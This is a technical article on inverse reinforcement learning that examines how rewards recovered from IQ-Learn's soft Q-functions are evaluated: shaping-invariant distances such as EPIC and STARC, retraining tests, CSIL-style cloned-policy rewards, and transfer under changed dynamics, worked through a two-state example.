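An error in the learned soft Q-function that depends only on the state does less damage than its size suggests, because it amounts to potential shaping, which leaves the policy unchanged. A perfect imitation score therefore doesn't rule out such an error.

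When errors in the learned Q-values differ between actions, they spread to the recovered rewards of other actions. Suppose the learned Q for switching out of state 0 is too high by 0.1 and every other Q-value is correct. The recovered reward for that action is then too high by 0.1. The soft value of state 0 also rises by 0.06, which lowers the recovered rewards of the two actions that lead there, staying in state 0 and switching out of state 1, by 0.03 each.

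Several remedies limit the damage without removing it. LS-IQ clips the targets for Q to the range that its bounded rewards allow, which stops the values from exploding. But at γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that range runs from −100 to 100, which is easily wide enough to allow errors of size 1. A smaller discount factor would reduce the magnification. However, when Garg and colleagues set γ = 0 on a pole-balancing task with one demonstration, the imitator's score fell sharply during training, whereas training was stable at γ = 0.99.

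Belomestny and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from the log of the policy, which is small, and never learning a large Q. They show that errors in the policy don't grow when the reward is computed from it, as long as the dynamics are known. When the dynamics have to be approximated, the long horizon matters again, because their bound multiplies the error in the approximate dynamics by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 198 at γ = 0.99. The bound is also a worst case, and it covers only the average error over the places the expert visits, so it guarantees nothing about rewards elsewhere.

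## What correlations with the true reward show

The penalty, the sampling and the network can each make the recovered reward differ from the expert's. Researchers know the true reward in a simulator, so they can measure how far the recovered reward is from it. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the recovered rewards rise in a straight line with the true ones, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they fall in a straight line. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. This suits IQ-Learn, where the size of the reward depends on training settings. But the result depends heavily on whether researchers correlate the rewards of single steps or the totals of whole episodes.

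### The published figures

Garg and colleagues report one correlation for each of five environments.

| Environment | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | land a spacecraft | 0.92 |
| Hopper | make a one-legged robot hop forwards | 0.99 |
| Half-Cheetah | make a two-legged robot run | 0.86 |
| Pong | play the Atari game from screen images | 0.67 |

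The paper describes the Hopper rewards as "almost linear with the actual rewards" and concludes that the method can be used for inverse reinforcement learning. The Hopper comparison used total rewards per episode, after training on 10 demonstrations. The paper doesn't state which episodes were compared, how many there were, or whether the totals were discounted. For the other four environments, it doesn't state whether the correlation is between episodes or single steps. It gives no spread across training runs for any of the five environments.

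The CartPole correlation of 0.99 almost certainly compares episode totals too. In the standard version of the task, the true reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls or time runs out, so a per-step correlation would be undefined. The true total is the number of steps in the episode. Some episodes must have ended in failure, because a perfect expert would always reach the time limit and every true total would be the same.

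On Hopper, Garg and colleagues also measured the correlation with the true reward for two other imitation methods. GAIL, which rewards a learner for fooling a classifier that separates its steps from the expert's, reached 0.90. SQIL, which gives the learner a reward of 1 on the expert's steps and 0 on its own, reached 0.72. Since SQIL only labels who took each step and never tries to infer a reward, its 0.72 is a better baseline for this test than 0, and IQ-Learn's lead over the baseline is smaller than its score of 0.99 suggests.

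Li, Huang and Su (2025) made a more recent measurement in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*. Their method, IQ-MPC, trains Q with IQ-Learn's objective alongside a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. IQ-MPC computes rewards by the usual subtraction, using the next state the world model predicts, and uses these rewards to plan three steps ahead. The paper compares its rewards with IQ-Learn's on four simulated robots.

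| Task | IQ-Learn | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Walker Run | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped Run | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For Cheetah Run, the paper also plots recovered rewards against true ones, using five trajectories from the trained IQ-MPC agent. It doesn't state which trajectories were used for the table or whether both methods were scored on the same ones. IQ-MPC also imitated the expert better on several tasks, so part of the gap could come from better policies visiting different states.

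The plot probably shows single steps, because Li and colleagues report that the recovered rewards vary more where the true reward is high, and five totals would be too few to see that. They attribute the extra variation to the many equivalent rewards that explain an expert, and say the maximum-entropy objective picks the one with the highest entropy. Many equivalent rewards do explain an expert, but it is doubtful that the objective picks among them this way, because without its penalty it has the same value for all of them. Errors in Q could also cause the variation, and the plot alone isn't enough to distinguish them from shaping.

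The same method thus gets 0.99 on one hopping robot and 0.49 on another. The two tasks differ in physics, rewards and code, so the comparison is rough, but the way episodes end may explain part of the gap. In the Hopper task that Garg and colleagues used, an episode ends when the robot falls, whereas the episodes that Li and colleagues used have a fixed length of 500 steps. For the running cheetah, whose episodes don't end early in either study, the two figures are much closer, at 0.86 and 0.79.

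### Why episode totals test little

Along an episode, the terms that potential shaping adds to the discounted total cancel, except for c(s₀), the potential of the starting state, and a final term that vanishes if the episode is long. If every episode starts in the same state, shaping therefore adds the same constant to every discounted total, and the correlation with the true totals is exactly 1. This holds for every reward in the family, even those whose individual values are very different from the true reward's.

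Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make this argument about a measure they call episode return correlation in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They add that when starting states vary, shaping can push the correlation to almost any value. The correlation can therefore overstate or understate how well a learned reward matches the true one, depending on where the episodes start.

The two-state world shows both. The expert acts forever, and we correlate its discounted totals under the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) with its discounted totals under four other rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. In the last column, episodes start in state 0 with probability 0.38 and in state 1 with probability 0.62. The second reward is the smallest-norm one, which the squared penalty selects as the penalty shrinks to zero.

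| Reward | Single steps | Totals, same start | Totals, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.37, 0.03, 0.23, −0.17) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.76 |
| (0, −1, 2, 3) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | −0.71 | 1 | −0.5 |

The single-step column counts the four state-action pairs equally. Weighting them by how often this expert visits them gives the same 0 and 0.45 for the first two rewards.

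The first row is easy to check. At every step the expert is in state 1 with probability 0.62, regardless of what happened before. The true total is X₀ + 0.5X₁ + 0.25X₂ + …, where Xₜ is 1 if the expert is in state 1 at step t and 0 if it is in state 0. The reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) rewards state 1 one step early, so its total is the same sum without X₀. X₀ accounts for three quarters of the variance in the true total, so the correlation is the square root of the remaining quarter, or 0.5. With a fixed start, X₀ doesn't vary and the two totals always differ by the same amount.

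If researchers add up rewards without discounting, the potentials don't fully cancel. Each later state leaves a remainder of (1 − γ)c(s), which is 1% of its potential at γ = 0.99. Over a thousand steps, these remainders can add up to ten times the average potential, so the correlation could fall below 1 even if every trajectory starts in the same state.

There is a second reason why totals are easy to match. In transition form, the recovered reward is the log-probability of the action under the learned policy π_Q, plus shaping by the soft values:

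r(s,a,s') = log π_Q(a|s) + V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s').

The soft values of later states cancel along an episode, as potentials do, so the discounted total of the recovered rewards is the soft value of the starting state plus the discounted sum of the learned policy's log-probabilities for the actions taken. (If the entropy weight isn't 1, it multiplies the log-probabilities.) In the two-state world, an episode that starts in state 0 and always heads for state 1 has a total of 1.95 − 0.47 × 2, or about 1, which is the true total.

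The recovered total ranks episodes with the same start only by how likely the learned policy was to act that way. If the episodes range from clumsy to expert, the clumsy ones will get low recovered totals because they contain actions that are improbable under the learned policy, and low true totals because they are clumsy. Good imitation therefore leads to a high correlation, and adding up the log-probabilities of a behavioural cloning policy would produce one too.

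A high correlation is even easier to get when episodes end on failure. In CartPole, any constant positive reward gives totals that correlate perfectly with the true ones, because both are proportional to episode length. Hopper's reward includes a bonus for each step the robot stays up, so its totals also grow with episode length. A recovered reward could correlate highly with them by being positive on average, without distinguishing fast hopping from slow.

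Gleave and colleagues found both kinds of error in experiments. In one task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and must reach the middle. A sparse reward gives 1 near the middle, and a dense reward adds shaping based on the distance to it, so the two are equivalent. With random starting positions, the correlation between their totals was about 0.37, which is a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 (perfect correlation) to 1 (perfect negative correlation).

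The opposite error, a high correlation for a misleading reward, occurred in a maze where an agent must go round a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert never goes near that state, so on expert episodes the totals under Mirage and the true reward were less than 0.00001 apart. Their correlation was therefore practically perfect, even though Mirage would send a new learner to the wrong place.

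### Why single steps can mislead too

Comparing single steps removes the cancellation, and then the correlation depends on which representative the method returns. In the two-state world, only the difference d = c(1) − c(0) matters, because adding the same potential to both states just adds a constant. The per-step correlation with the true reward works out as

(1 + d) / √(1.25d² + 2d + 1).

The correlation with the true reward is 1 at d = 0 and 0 at d = −1, and it approaches −0.89 as d becomes very negative. Rewards that explain the expert equally well can therefore have any correlation between −0.89 and 1, so a low correlation doesn't show that a reward is useless for copying the expert.

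A high correlation doesn't show that the reward is useful either. For example, the reward (0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 1.3) is close to the true reward in every entry and has a per-step correlation of 0.86 with it. Under this reward, staying in state 0 forever is worth 0.6, while switching to state 1 and staying there is worth −0.3 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.4. From state 1, moving to state 0 and staying there is worth 1.6, while staying in state 1 is worth 1.4. The best policy under this reward is therefore to go to state 0 and stay there, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

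The errors in this example are only 0.3 each, but they favour the wrong action in both states. Most of the variation in the true reward is between states, but the agent's choice depends on the smaller differences between actions and between their consequences. A correlation over all steps mostly reflects the variation between states.

Because correlation ignores constant offsets, it can also hide a serious error in tasks where episodes can end early. If a recovered reward equals the true one minus 10 at every step, the per-step correlation is 1, but a learner trained on it could do best by ending the episode immediately, for example by falling over.

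### Removing the shaping before comparing

Researchers have designed distances between rewards that don't depend on the choice of representative. The earliest is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It first converts each reward to a canonical form,

C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') − E[r(s,A,S')] + γE[r(s',A,S')] − γE[r(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are states and actions drawn at random. The second term subtracts the average reward for leaving s, the third adds back the discounted average for leaving s', and the fourth removes a constant. If someone adds shaping c(s) − γc(s') to the reward, the four changes sum to zero, so every shaped version has the same canonical form.

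EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

In the two-state world, with all states and actions equally likely, the canonical form of the true reward is (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) on the four possible moves. All four rewards in the last table have this same canonical form, so their EPIC distance from the true reward is 0, even for the one with a correlation of −0.71. The canonical form of the misleading reward (0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 1.3) is (0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.05), which is −0.2 times that of the true reward, so its distance is 1. EPIC distance is therefore correct in all the cases where the plain correlation is wrong.

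Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the true return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. Regret is at most 16K‖r‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds for any dynamics, because the canonical form doesn't use them. But it is very loose. In the two-state world with uniform coverage, K can be as large as 8, and the bound is then uninformative unless the distance is below 0.01.

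The choice of transitions also matters in practice. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from the expert, 0.017 on those from an agent acting at random, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Checking a recovered reward only on transitions from the expert, or from a good imitator, could miss such an error. Gleave and colleagues point out that every black-box test of a reward has this limitation, including retraining a policy on it.

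EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, but as a result it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because it wasn't trained on them, and that this distorts the distance. The paper proposes DARD, which samples the next states in the canonical form from the environment's dynamics, so the evaluation stays closer to the transitions the learned reward was trained on. DARD is also unaffected by shaping, but the paper doesn't derive a regret bound for it.

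This objection applies to rewards computed from Q. The averaged form, r_Q(s,a), assigns the same reward to every next state, including impossible ones, so two members of the family can differ by more than shaping on impossible transitions. The EPIC distance is exactly 0 in the two-state world because random actions lead to both states equally often from either state. Without that symmetry, two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can have a positive EPIC distance.

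Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by also removing S'-redistribution, which covers any change on impossible transitions. One way to do it is to pick a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and work out its value V(s) under the reward being tested. The canonical reward is then the average of

r(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s')

over next states. In the two-state world the random policy's values under the true reward are 0.5 and 1.5, and the formula again gives (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25). Dividing each canonical reward by its length removes the scale, and the distance between the results is the STARC distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves it so that it runs from 0 to 1.

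STARC has the strongest guarantees of the three. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret relative to the range of achievable returns, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies produces a large relative regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call these properties soundness and completeness, and prove that any other distance with both must agree with STARC up to constant factors. They show that EPIC isn't sound, because its regret bound grows with the size of the reward, and shaping can make a reward very large without changing how much an agent can gain or lose.

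The STARC paper tested 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Using a different measure of length raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of length measure lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

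Estimation is a bigger problem in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, when the correct value is 0. Their scale runs to 2 because they didn't halve the distance. A random reward came out at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71, so the order was right. They argue that this is enough for ranking rewards, but it isn't enough to show that a recovered reward is equivalent to the true one.

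All three distances ignore scale and compare policies by reward alone, without the entropy bonus. The distance between a reward and its double is therefore 0, although doubling the reward changes what a soft-optimal agent does. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes rescaling as preserving the policy, which is true for an agent that maximises reward alone but not for a soft-optimal one.

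### What these distances measure in a reward computed from Q

Garg and colleagues and Li and colleagues report Pearson correlations without removing shaping. Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC, which removes shaping before comparing rewards, to rewards from AIRL, the adversarial method that splits its classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. In the maze, with coverage from random actions, the distance from the true reward was 0.57 for the state-only version and 0.78 for the version that also takes actions as input. These distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.35 and −0.2 once shaping is removed. A model trained directly on reward labels had a distance of 0.04, and one trained on preferences between trajectories had a distance of 0.07. An inferred reward can therefore still correlate poorly with the true reward after shaping is removed.

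For IQ-Learn, the result of such a test would depend only on the policy. The transition form equals log π_Q(a|s) plus shaping with the potential V_Q, as the formula for totals showed. Removing the shaping therefore removes V_Q and leaves the canonical form of the log-policy, so two Q-functions with the same softmax policy would get the same score no matter how much their recovered rewards differed.

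STARC distance would be a fairer test of IQ-Learn than a per-step correlation, because the score couldn't fall if the penalty selected a poor representative from a set of equivalent rewards. If the distance were 0, a perfect optimiser could use the recovered reward in place of the true one in the same environment. But a behavioural cloning policy with the same action probabilities would get the same distance if its log-probabilities were used as the reward. As with Deep PQR, errors in the probabilities of actions the expert rarely takes could also distort the result.

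A per-step correlation depends on V_Q, and therefore on the choice of representative. A high correlation across varied states would be evidence that the penalty happened to select a reward close to the true one in that environment. The penalty isn't designed to do this, so the result wouldn't carry over to an environment with a different reward. Li and colleagues' figures for IQ-Learn range from 0.49 to 0.88. This spread is consistent with a match that varies from task to task, but errors in the learned policies could also produce it.

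## Training a new policy on the recovered reward

Retraining seems to be a harder test than correlation. The researcher freezes the recovered reward, trains a new, randomly initialized policy on it in the original environment, and scores that policy under the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has learned a policy rather than a reward. But passing this test doesn't show that a reward computed from a Q-function captures what the expert wanted.

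### Why the new learner copies Q

Take any Q-function at all and use the transition form of its reward, Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s'). The new learner's soft Bellman equation adds the discounted value of the next state to this reward. If we try Q itself as the solution, the right-hand side is

E[Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s') + γV_Q(s')] = Q(s,a),

so Q satisfies the equation. The equation has only one solution, so a learner that solves it ends up with Q, and its policy is the softmax of Q.

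This calculation uses neither the expert nor the transition law. The two next-state terms cancel whichever state the agent reaches, so the calculation still holds when the dynamics change. Garg and colleagues' lemma about the softmax of Q covers the averaged reward under the original dynamics.

For example, let Q be (1, 0, 0, 1) in the two-state world. This Q is unrelated to the expert, since it favours going to state 0. Both soft values are 1.31, and the recovered reward is (0.34, −0.66, −0.66, 0.34). A new learner trained on this reward goes to state 0 with probability 0.73, the same probability that the softmax of Q gives.

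A Q-function needs only the right gaps between actions in each state to match the expert equally well. For example, adding 10 to the log of the expert's policy in state 0 and subtracting 10 from it in state 1 gives a Q-function whose recovered reward is (4.03, 14.53, −5.47, −15.97). The per-step correlation of this reward with the true reward is −0.89. A new learner trained on it still moves to state 1 with probability 0.62 from both states, exactly as the expert does, so it passes the retraining test.

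With exact computation, then, the new learner gets the same score as the original imitator. Retraining is a useful check of whether the learner can solve the problem and whether the networks approximate the functions well enough, but it doesn't test anything about the expert's aims.

Similar results occur with rewards that don't come from a Q-function. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model fitted directly to true rewards gave significantly different values from the true reward, but policies trained on each earned almost identical returns in both test environments.

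### What an error in the reward can cost

Real rewards contain errors, and there is a simple limit on the damage. Suppose the recovered reward is within ε of a correct one for every state and action. Any given policy's discounted total then differs between the two rewards by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ). The learner picks the policy that looks best under the recovered reward. That policy may look better than it is by ε/(1−γ), and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount. The learner therefore loses at most

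2ε/(1−γ).

The entropy bonus doesn't affect the argument, because it depends only on the policy and is the same under both rewards.

The loss can come close to this limit. The misleading reward (0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 1.3) is within 0.3 of the true one everywhere, so at γ = 0.5 the loss is at most 1.2. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy for the misleading reward loses 1 from either starting state.

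Any member of the family can serve as the correct reward here. For example, the reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is wrong by 1 for leaving state 1, but a new learner trained on it does no worse.

At γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss is 200ε. A 1% error in Q can produce a reward error of almost twice the largest reward R, so the bound allows a loss of 398R. That is more than the largest possible difference in total reward between the best and worst policies, which is 200R. The bound is therefore useful only if the reward is very accurate. The reward must also be accurate everywhere the learner might go, and the expert's data can't ensure that.

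### What retraining can still expose

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that modern deep imitation methods frequently return rewards that train policies far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. The paper attributes this to the training schedule. Classical methods solve the whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward, but GAIL and its relatives improve the policy only a little between adjustments, so nothing guarantees that the final reward can train a policy from scratch. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by averaging several reward networks, resetting the policy at random during training and using a more stable loss.

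This explanation applies to IQ-Learn only when actions are continuous, because the policy is then a separate network that can drift away from Q.

Sapora and colleagues also show why the choice among equivalent rewards affects the speed of retraining. If the shaping uses the optimal policy's value function, the learner doesn't need to plan ahead, just as it doesn't with the myopic reward. IQ-Learn's squared penalty also favours immediate rewards, so the reward it recovers may be easier to learn from than the expert's own.

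Errors outside the expert's data are a more serious problem. McKinney and colleagues studied them in rewards learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour rather than from demonstrations. In one task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agents that supplied the training data mostly stayed in that room, so the reward network had few examples from the other and sometimes gave it rewards that were too high. Some new learners did much better than the original agent, which had trained alongside the reward, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new learner did at least as well as the original agent.

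McKinney and colleagues also trained a simulated running cheetah, with 50 retraining runs for each setting. Training the original agent for longer raised its own score but lowered the scores of new agents trained on the learned reward. They suspect that the comparisons increasingly showed good running, so the reward gave little guidance to agents that could not yet run well. The length of retraining can matter too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards were near-optimal in three environments, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

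Computing the reward exactly from Q gives some protection against spurious Q-values. If Q is 100 too high in a state the expert never visited, the reward for acting there is also 100 too high, but at γ = 0.99 the reward for entering the state is 99 too low, which offsets the discounted gain. Clipping the rewards, as Chen and colleagues do, can prevent this offset.

A learner with a smaller entropy bonus than the inversion assumed can also exploit errors in the recovered reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reward is the log of a cloned policy. In the states the expert visits, the clone's most likely action has probability 0.6, so a learner with no entropy bonus can get at best −0.51 per step there, or −51 in total. The clone also gives probability 0.05 to an action that leads to an unfamiliar state, where it gives probability 0.99 to staying put. Moving to that state and staying there gives a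 reward of −3 once and about −0.01 per step afterwards, roughly −4 in total, so the learner goes there and never returns. With the original entropy weight, the bonus would balance the reward and the learner would copy the clone.

The entropy weight can also make a good reward fail. If IQ-Learn uses a weight of 0.01 in the two-state world, the rewards shrink in proportion. A new learner with a weight of 1 would move to state 1 with probability 0.501, because its entropy bonus outweighs the reward. Rescaling the reward or the weight fixes this.

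Rewards in the family produce different policies when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.9, a new learner heads for state 1 with probability 0.71 under the true reward, 0.62 under the myopic reward and 0.85 under (0, −1, 2, 3). But to tell which reward is right, the researcher would need to know what the expert would do at that discount.

These checks would be informative for IQ-Learn, but it is hard to find a published experiment that trains a policy from scratch on its recovered reward in the original environment. Garg and colleagues support their reward with correlations and pictures. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) tests IQ-Learn's reward on a simulated robot, but after a change in the dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020) comes closer to the right design because it trains a new agent to convergence on the reward each method learned, from as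 little as one demonstration. Classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the paper's own method both gave policies close to the expert's, but the experiments didn't include IQ-Learn.

### Using a cloned policy as the reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the retraining identity on purpose. Their method, CSIL, first clones the expert's policy, q, by supervised learning. It then defines the reward

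α (log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)),

where p is a prior policy that chooses uniformly at random and α is an entropy weight, here unrelated to IQ-Learn's penalty setting. Finally, it improves the clone by reinforcement learning on this reward. The log of the clone is a valid reward whatever the expert wanted, and subtracting the log of a uniform prior only shifts it by a constant.

The improvement step has to use a weight β smaller than α, because at β = α the clone is already the best policy for its own reward and further training would change nothing. In the two-state world, halving the weight raises the probability of heading for state 1 from 0.62 to 0.73, and removing it raises the probability to 1, as with the true reward.

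A smaller weight also makes the learner more likely to seek out unfamiliar states where the clone is confident. Watson and colleagues therefore want the clone to revert to the uniform prior away from the data. The reward is then positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in familiar states and zero in unfamiliar states, which encourages the learner to return to states the expert visited. Ordinary policy networks don't revert to the prior, so they use a wide final layer with periodic activations to approximate this. They also refine the reward during training so that the learner can't exploit its remaining errors.

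In a small table-based task with several goals, the expert scored 0.266, CSIL 0.257, IQ-Learn 0.244 and the clone alone 0.200. In a second task with a single goal and a forbidden state, all three imitation methods matched the expert's score of 1.237. When Watson and colleagues tested the finished policies with added wind, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, and IQ-Learn and the clone 0.002 each.

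CSIL closely matched the best of five other imitation methods on standard simulated robots, over ten runs each. On tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, it matched or beat the cloned policy, while methods that search for a saddle point did poorly. When Watson and colleagues started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, it quickly unlearned that policy because its initial rewards were random.

The results were weaker when the learner had only a fixed dataset and couldn't act in the environment. In that setting, no method solved the tasks with few demonstrations. CSIL also appeared unable to solve tasks that a policy cloned from many demonstrations couldn't solve.

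Some robot tasks end on success, and because CSIL's rewards were mostly positive, the learner had an incentive to avoid finishing them. Watson and colleagues subtracted an upper bound to make every reward negative. In a task that can end, this shift can change which behaviour is best. They chose it because it suits tasks with a goal, and could not have inferred it from the expert's actions alone.

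Watson and colleagues don't try to recover the expert's true reward, which they call "a reasonable compromise in practice". They point out that identifying it would take demonstrations from two environments or two discount factors, which someone teaching one robot one task rarely has.

### Improving a large robot model

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply CSIL++, an improved version of CSIL, to pi-0.5, a large Physical Intelligence model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. They first fine-tune pi-0.5 on demonstrations, then freeze it. A much smaller network, cloned from the same demonstrations, provides the reward and continues to learn. The robot executes the average of the two models' actions.

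They tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each. The table gives the median cumulative regret over 500,000 steps across five runs. A score of 0 means the policy always succeeded, and 5 means it never did. ResFit learns corrections to the frozen model's actions using the task's sparse success signal. XQC is a reinforcement learning algorithm that here starts from the same clone as CSIL++ but also uses the sparse signal.

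| Task | pi-0.5 alone | CSIL++ | ResFit | XQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.79 |
| Coffee | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 3.12 |
| Mug Cleanup | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 4.12 |
| Threading | 4.30 | 1.04 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Nut Assembly | 3.90 | 3.60 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.54 |

CSIL++ raised the success rate on Threading from 14% to 92%. It made little progress on Nut Assembly, although it was the only method that didn't unlearn what pi-0.5 could already do. ResFit did better on Coffee and Mug Cleanup. On a real robot pushing a cube along a track, CSIL++ became nearly perfect after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes. Giving pi-0.5 the same number of extra demonstration steps raised its success rate to only about 50%.

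The comparison with XQC suggests that the learned reward helps, but CSIL++ also penalises departures from the cloned policy, which may explain part of the improvement. Some information about the goal also comes from the simulator rather than the demonstrations. The simulator ends an episode when the robot succeeds, so negative rewards give the learner an incentive to succeed quickly.

A shaped reward is useful to someone who wants a more capable robot because it gives feedback at every step and starts out consistent with the policy it is meant to improve. But when the expert is imperfect, Scherer and colleagues warn, CSIL++ reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. For example, a person may pause unintentionally before threading a needle. If the pauses are common enough for the clone to learn them, the robot will be rewarded for pausing too.

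## Using the recovered reward under changed dynamics

An engineer who wants the same behaviour in the same environment can keep the copied policy. Recovering a reward is more useful when the environment changes, because the reward might still apply. With a worn motor, a heavier load or a slippery floor, a copied policy would repeat movements that no longer work.

### The two-state world with its actions swapped

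Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in the two-state world, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" leaves it where it is. The true reward is still (0, 0, 1, 1). Both states can still be reached from either one in a single step, so an agent trained on the true reward still lands in state 1 with probability 0.62 at every step, but uses the opposite actions to get there.

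One way to carry the recovered reward into this world is to keep the old Q-function and apply the transition form to each step the new learner takes. Choosing "stay" in state 0 now leads to state 1, so its reward is 0.974 − 0.5 × 2.948 = −0.5. The four rewards, in the usual order, are (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Because the retraining identity holds under any dynamics, the new learner ends up with the old Q and the old expert's policy. It chooses "switch" in state 0 and "stay" in state 1, each with probability 0.62. Both actions now lead to state 0, so it lands in state 1 with probability 0.38. The Q in this example is exactly right, so more data or a better network wouldn't help.

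Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. For any new dynamics, they give the reward under which the old Q and the old policy remain optimal:

r(s,a) + γ E_old[V(s')] − γ E_new[V(s')],

where V is the old soft value. The transition form produces exactly this reward on average, because it subtracts the value of wherever the agent lands in the new world. They present the result as an opportunity, since solving a task in a safe environment also solves some other task in a dangerous one. For reward transfer it is a problem, because the other task isn't the one the expert was doing.

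The alternative is to compute the averaged reward before the dynamics change and store it as a fixed table. With the exact Q, the table is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the new learner behaves correctly. But IQ-Learn's penalty selects a different member of the family, and as the penalty vanishes the table becomes (−0.37, 0.03, 0.23, −0.17). In the swapped world, the reward for an action that leads to state 1 is 0.4 lower than for one that leads to state 0. The value of state 1 is 0.2 higher than that of state 0 under this reward, but discounting reduces that advantage to 0.1, so the learner lands in state 1 with probability 0.43.

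The stored table fails because potential shaping is harmless only under the dynamics that produced it. The table contains c(s) − γ E_old[c(s')], but the terms that cancel in the new world are c(s) − γ E_new[c(s')]. The difference is a real change to the reward:

γ (E_new[c(s')] − E_old[c(s')]).

In the swapped world, the log-odds of heading for state 1 are 0.5 + d, where d = c(1) − c(0), but in the original world they are 0.5 regardless of d.

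| Stored reward | d | Lands in state 1, original world | Lands in state 1, swapped world |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 2, 3) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), the true reward | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| (−0.37, 0.03, 0.23, −0.17) | −0.8 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | −2 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is the log of the expert's policy plus a constant, so storing it has the same effect as copying the expert's actions. The errors are larger for a learner without an entropy bonus, which always heads for state 0 if d is below −0.5. The smallest-norm reward would then produce the worst behaviour, although it reproduces the expert perfectly in the original world.

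Adamczyk and colleagues also show how to reuse an old solution correctly. The new Q equals the old Q plus a correction, which is the solution of a smaller learning problem. That problem's reward is γ(E_new[V(s')] − E_old[V(s')]), and its entropy bonus measures departures from the old policy. In the swapped world, the correction adds 0.5 to every action that now leads to state 1 and subtracts 0.5 from the others, which gives the right Q. But this works only if the old soft values are the true ones. If Q is the shifted version whose soft values are both zero, the correction is zero and the learner keeps its old policy.

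### IQ-Learn's tests of changed conditions

Garg and colleagues describe IQ-Learn as robust to distribution shifts, based on two experiments. In LunarLander, they moved the spacecraft's starting position from near the top centre of the screen to the top-left corner but kept the demonstrations from the original task. When IQ-Learn trained only on the recorded demonstrations, it failed, and the lander tended to fly off the screen. When it could practise in the modified environment, it learned to move sideways to the centre and then land as the expert did, with an average score of 250 from 10 demonstrations. Penalising the rewards on the learner's own steps as well as the expert's helped.

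The other experiment used a simulated arm that must reach a target whose position changes at random every episode. Each demonstration had a different target, and each score is the average over 100 episodes with different targets. The expert scored about 990.

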